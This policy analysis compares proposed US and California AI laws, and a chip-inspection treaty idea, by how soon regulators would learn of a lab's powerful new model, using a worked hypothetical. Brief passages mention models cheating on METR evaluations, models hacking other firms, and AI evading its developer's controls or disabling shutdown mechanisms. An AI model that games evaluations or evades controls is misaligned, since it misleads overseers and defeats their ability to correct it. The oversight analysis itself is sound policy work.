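| Proposal | Who tests | When could the government step in? | AI that does AI research |
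|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the lab | Before in-house use or release, and in emergencies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A lab needs approval before release | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | If a model is dangerous | Disclosure and audits |
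| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the lab may pay | If a listed, large-scale risk is imminent | No reported limit |
| California's recommendations | Independent evaluators with continuing oversight | In an emergency | A possible cap on the computing it uses |

None of the five appears to require a lab to report AGI as such. They differ most in how early the regulator would hear about a new model, and MONITOR shows how much that depends on which event requires approval. If approval took 60 days, the hypothetical lab would have to apply by 3 July to release its model on 1 September, so the regulator would hear about the model 124 days after the test. If the lab decided never to release it, it might never apply. The SAFE draft also covers in-house use and would involve the regulator almost four months sooner.

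MONITOR's compensating strength is that a lab can't sell a model it hasn't shown to the regulator, so the incentive to disclose doesn't depend on whether the lab can afford a fine. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration already does in effect, which suggests that labs could tolerate it.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. But it may be the most useful for disclosure because it includes reporting and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. A lab whose new model took over much of its research would have something to report even if the model seemed safe.

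The July version, described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), provides for emergency orders against a model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal liability for willful violations. The lab could request a quick hearing, at which the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. The fines enforce emergency orders, not capability reporting. If Congress applied the same daily maximum to late reports, a report 184 days late could cost the hypothetical lab $1.84 billion. That is more than the $1.4 billion the partner would save by delaying its payment, but less than the $2.4 billion the lab might expect to gain by avoiding a delayed release.

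In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in Accounting Today, Jim Germer (2026) called the July bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks. His argument also applies to disclosure. If the hypothetical lab had to log every threshold test within a day, in a form it could not later alter, an investigator in September could establish what it knew in March. Without such a log, the lab could plausibly describe the March result as a rough early trial.

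### Government testers or licensed verifiers

SAFE would put government employees in AI labs, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license these verifiers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensed verifiers. It says the government can't simply run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet and someone has to keep rebuilding them as models improve. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensing system would give them a proper market and attract investment and staff. The argument is strong on measurement, because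 the disputes over harnesses and cheating have shown how much skill it takes to establish what a model can do, and a new government office would start with few people who have that skill.

The case for the verifiers' independence is weaker, because labs could pick lenient ones, as they could under California's SB 813. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless someone gives them other tools. A paper she co-wrote also warns that the companies might capture the system or use it to keep out competitors. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that the company expects little difficulty under it, though that doesn't make the bill bad.

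Government testers wouldn't need the lab's repeat business, but they would have political superiors. All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Lau and colleagues describe a recent case in which, according to The New York Times, Commerce agents spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it did, a large supplier evidently has ways to reach the department, and the hypothetical partner would too, which should worry anyone relying on Commerce as the regulator.

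A mixture of private and government verification seems better than either alone. Private verifiers could do the difficult technical work, a government office could assign them to labs and pay them from a levy on the industry, and the verifiers could report threshold crossings to more than one agency. Then neither a lab nor one department's leaders could keep a result secret. None of the three bills appears to do exactly this, though any of them could be amended to do so.

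### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The most ambitious part of the SAFE draft, which goes beyond testing individual models, would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

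A growth limit of this kind would amount to a disclosure duty, because nobody could enforce it without regular measurements. Suppose CAISI adopted METR's time horizon as its measure and let the figure for a lab's best model double at most once every four months. A lab whose best model measured 20 hours on 1 November would have to stay at or below 40 hours until 1 March. It would have to report both figures, for unreleased models as well as those on sale.

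The limit would also give the lab a new reason to measure badly. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how cheating was scored that the model could be well within the limit or far beyond it. The government would have to set the scoring rules in advance and run at least some of the tests itself, which is presumably one reason to put its evaluators in the lab.

"No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), pointing out that companies write their own rules while their models hack other firms. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, stressed that the bill would give companies clear rules and let states add their own.

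The revised FRONTIER Act would also let stronger state laws survive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects to this and wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The objection is stronger for disclosure, because a lab that had to report the same test to several states in different forms would waste effort and might give inconsistent answers by accident. Congress could solve that by having the states accept one federal form, while leaving them free to ask for more.

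Timing is a more serious problem. SAFE would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028, a year after the hypothetical lab released its model.

### Anthropic's two positions

Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and visit labs periodically. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found that a listed risk was imminent would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from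 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic spokesperson defended these as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. The case for a narrow blocking power is that a vague one would let an administration punish companies it disliked. A narrow power might also encourage disclosure, since a lab has less reason to hide a model if it knows that reporting it is unlikely to stop the release.

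But the draft made the duty to report equally narrow, so an evaluator who found an extraordinarily capable but harmless model would not have had to report it to Commerce. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which could have ended existing reporting without replacing it.

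Six weeks later, Dario Amodei published a much stronger outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements, including risk assessments before a lab trains an advanced model or uses it in-house, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and government power to block unsafe models. Amodei presents the outline as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state laws.

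His outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is a promising idea for disclosure, if the wait starts when the lab reports the model. The hypothetical lab would then want to report on 1 March, because any delay in reporting would also delay its use of the model. It could start using the model on 30 April after a 60-day wait, or on 30 May after 90 days. Most of the other proposals give a lab a reason to delay its report. A lab could still use the model secretly during the wait, but its researchers would have to take part, and an embedded evaluator might notice.

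Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice, although outsiders can't easily check how much of the delay was voluntary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that good practice makes today's systems safer but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also doubts the company's strategy of leading by example, because staying at the front encourages rivals to race.

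### California's recommendations

California could act sooner than Congress. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations that would let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency, keep independent evaluators at every major lab, and require shutdown mechanisms that a lab's own AI could not disable. They would also let the state limit how much computing a lab devotes to AI that does AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has promised to follow through.

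Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, enthusiastically supports legislating in California. He thinks AI might start doing essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027, so he sees little use in laws that take effect much later. He also points out that labs could not move all their researchers out of California within a few months, and that the state's governor and legislature broadly agree, while a federal bill would have to survive a presidential veto. His timetable is disputable, but the argument about speed holds even if he is off by a year or two. He sees a court challenge as the main danger.

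A cap on research computing would require labs to account for their chips, and those records could expose a hidden training run. At the hypothetical lab, a 10 percent cap would limit AI-run research to 21.6 million of the 216 million chip-hours available each month. The lab would have to report its use monthly, and evaluators could compare the total with the partner's bills.

But a lab could easily manipulate the split between uses, since a supplier can't readily tell research from customer use. A lab over the cap could relabel some research as product testing. So the evaluators would need to see what the agents were doing, and the state would have to decide when a person's involvement means research no longer counts as "AI-run".

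The recommendations would change the partner's position little. It could not veto an evaluator, but it would hold some of the evidence, so the state would need a way to demand its billing records. A partner based in another state might contest that demand for months.

### Reports on AI's role in research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework, which includes confidential quarterly reports on research automation, would require less than the bills and be easier to run. DiMolfetta notes that it would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models while Clayton's task force works out the government's relationship with the labs.

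The lab supplies the figures and decides, at least at first, whether a change is material enough to report between quarters. The government sees a summary, so it would need evaluators or employees to tell it if the summary was wrong. The partner has no role. Under this arrangement, a lab could easily skew its figures by changing what it counts as a task. Even so, quarterly figures create a record. If a lab reported 20 percent in March and 70 percent in June, officials would know to ask about the months in between.

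The framework works best in combination with other proposals. SAFE's limits on growth and California's cap on computing would both depend on the information it provides, and auditors under the revised FRONTIER Act would check that information. On its own, the framework would miss a lab that built a very general model and used it for everything except research.

### Taking the partner out

Representative Pramila Jayapal is almost alone in proposing to change the relationship between labs and their partners. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, draws on how the government licenses national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a new authority would approve smaller companies and manage federal testing, paid for by charter fees.

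Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. The framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. The hypothetical partner would probably have to sell its 27 percent stake and could not pay $35 billion for more shares. It could still rent computing to the lab, but it would lose most of its reasons to want a breakthrough kept quiet.

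Removing the milestone payment would lose the best record of when the hypothetical lab's model passed, because two companies with opposing interests have to agree on that payment. A supplier with no stake and no milestone would know little beyond how much computing it had sold. The lab would also need to raise the money elsewhere, perhaps from funds that understand the technology less well and ask fewer questions.

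Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. If the certificate had to list the thresholds that any model had passed, an executive who left one out would risk prosecution. The charter's main difficulty is that the framework doesn't define an "AI company". Amazon rents out chips, resells other companies' models and builds its own, so the definition would determine whether the law broke it up or barely affected it.

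### Bans and shared limits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN reports that their summary defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". On a broad reading, that definition would include AGI. Supporters argue that slowing down isn't enough if companies can't control what they build.

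A ban would discourage disclosure, because the hypothetical lab would be reporting its own offense and would risk losing the model, the $35 billion and possibly the company. A ban would therefore need evaluators who can find a model without the lab's help, or a safe harbor for a lab that stops and reports at once.

OpenAI's proposal is milder. Hashim and colleagues report that around the time of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Standards that limit capability would have to apply to every leading lab, because a lab that stops at an agreed level loses customers to one that doesn't. Each lab would then want proof that its rivals had stopped too. This gives the companies a selfish reason to support outside inspection, which few of these proposals do, though they might prefer an inspector who reports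 only to them.

Requiring disclosure only from American labs could also help Chinese labs catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that the United States could restrict its own labs without necessarily losing the lead, partly because slower American releases would give Chinese labs less to copy. If that is right, American lawmakers needn't wait for a treaty before requiring disclosure. However, the estimate is based on public releases and computing. An announcement that a threshold is reachable could help a rival even if it had nothing to copy.

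A treaty would need a way to verify what labs in another country are doing. The most carefully specified early proposal, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), has three parts. First, software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in memory. Second, each lab would keep enough information about its training runs to prove to an inspector where those weights came from. Third, governments would track the supply of advanced chips so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. The design is meant to protect trade secrets by letting an inspector check a lab's claims without taking its models or data.

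Random inspections are more likely to detect large runs than small ones. If a hidden run used 100,000 of the hypothetical lab's 300,000 chips, and each of those chips held a snapshot of it, an inspector who picked 10 chips at random would miss the run (2/3)^10 of the time, or about 1.7 percent. The test on 1 March used 1,000 chips for one day. An inspector would have to examine about 208 chips to have an even chance of finding one that took part, and that chip would need to have saved a snapshot that day.

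A treaty built on Shavit's method could establish that a lab had trained a very large model, but inspectors would then have to find out what the model could do. The method requires secure chip software, cooperation from the few companies that make advanced chips, and governments willing to admit foreign inspectors. Shavit described several of the technical steps as unsolved. The partner that runs the data center would have to let the inspectors in, so a treaty would have to bind partners as well as labs.

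### The hypothetical lab under three of these structures

Suppose first that the lab has only a safety committee with powers like those of OpenAI's. The model passes on 1 March, the partner hears by 3 March and pays by 10 March. Managers can't easily hide $35 billion from the board, whose meetings the committee's chair attends, so by mid-March the committee knows that something has passed a milestone. It asks for safety tests, finds no serious danger and lets the release go ahead. Nobody outside the lab and its partner hears anything until 1 September. If the committee had found a danger and stopped the release, the public might never have heard.

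Suppose that Anthropic's October draft is law. The lab hires a registered evaluator, who visits once a quarter, starts work on 1 April and finishes on 14 May. The new model astonishes her, but she finds no imminent risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage, so she sends Commerce no report. Her contract with the lab forbids her to tell anyone else. If the law had one more sentence, requiring evaluators to report within 72 hours any model that reaches a listed capability threshold, Commerce would learn of the model by 17 May, 77 days after the original test and more than three months before the release.

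Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would already be working at the lab when the model passes. The lab may test the model on 1 March but can't use it internally until the evaluators have examined it, so the lab has to tell them within days or leave its best model idle. If the examination takes six weeks, the lab loses 42 of its 184 days of private use. The lab might try to avoid this by describing ordinary work as further testing, so the evaluators would have to watch for researchers whose tests kept producing useful code. The partner could complain to the commerce secretary about the delay but could not keep the evaluators out.

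Commerce would then learn about the model at about the same time as the partner. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Transformer's account of the draft mentions a duty to tell the public, so the secretary would decide the timing of any announcement. AP reports that President Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the American stock market, and a secretary who shared that view might well wait until September.
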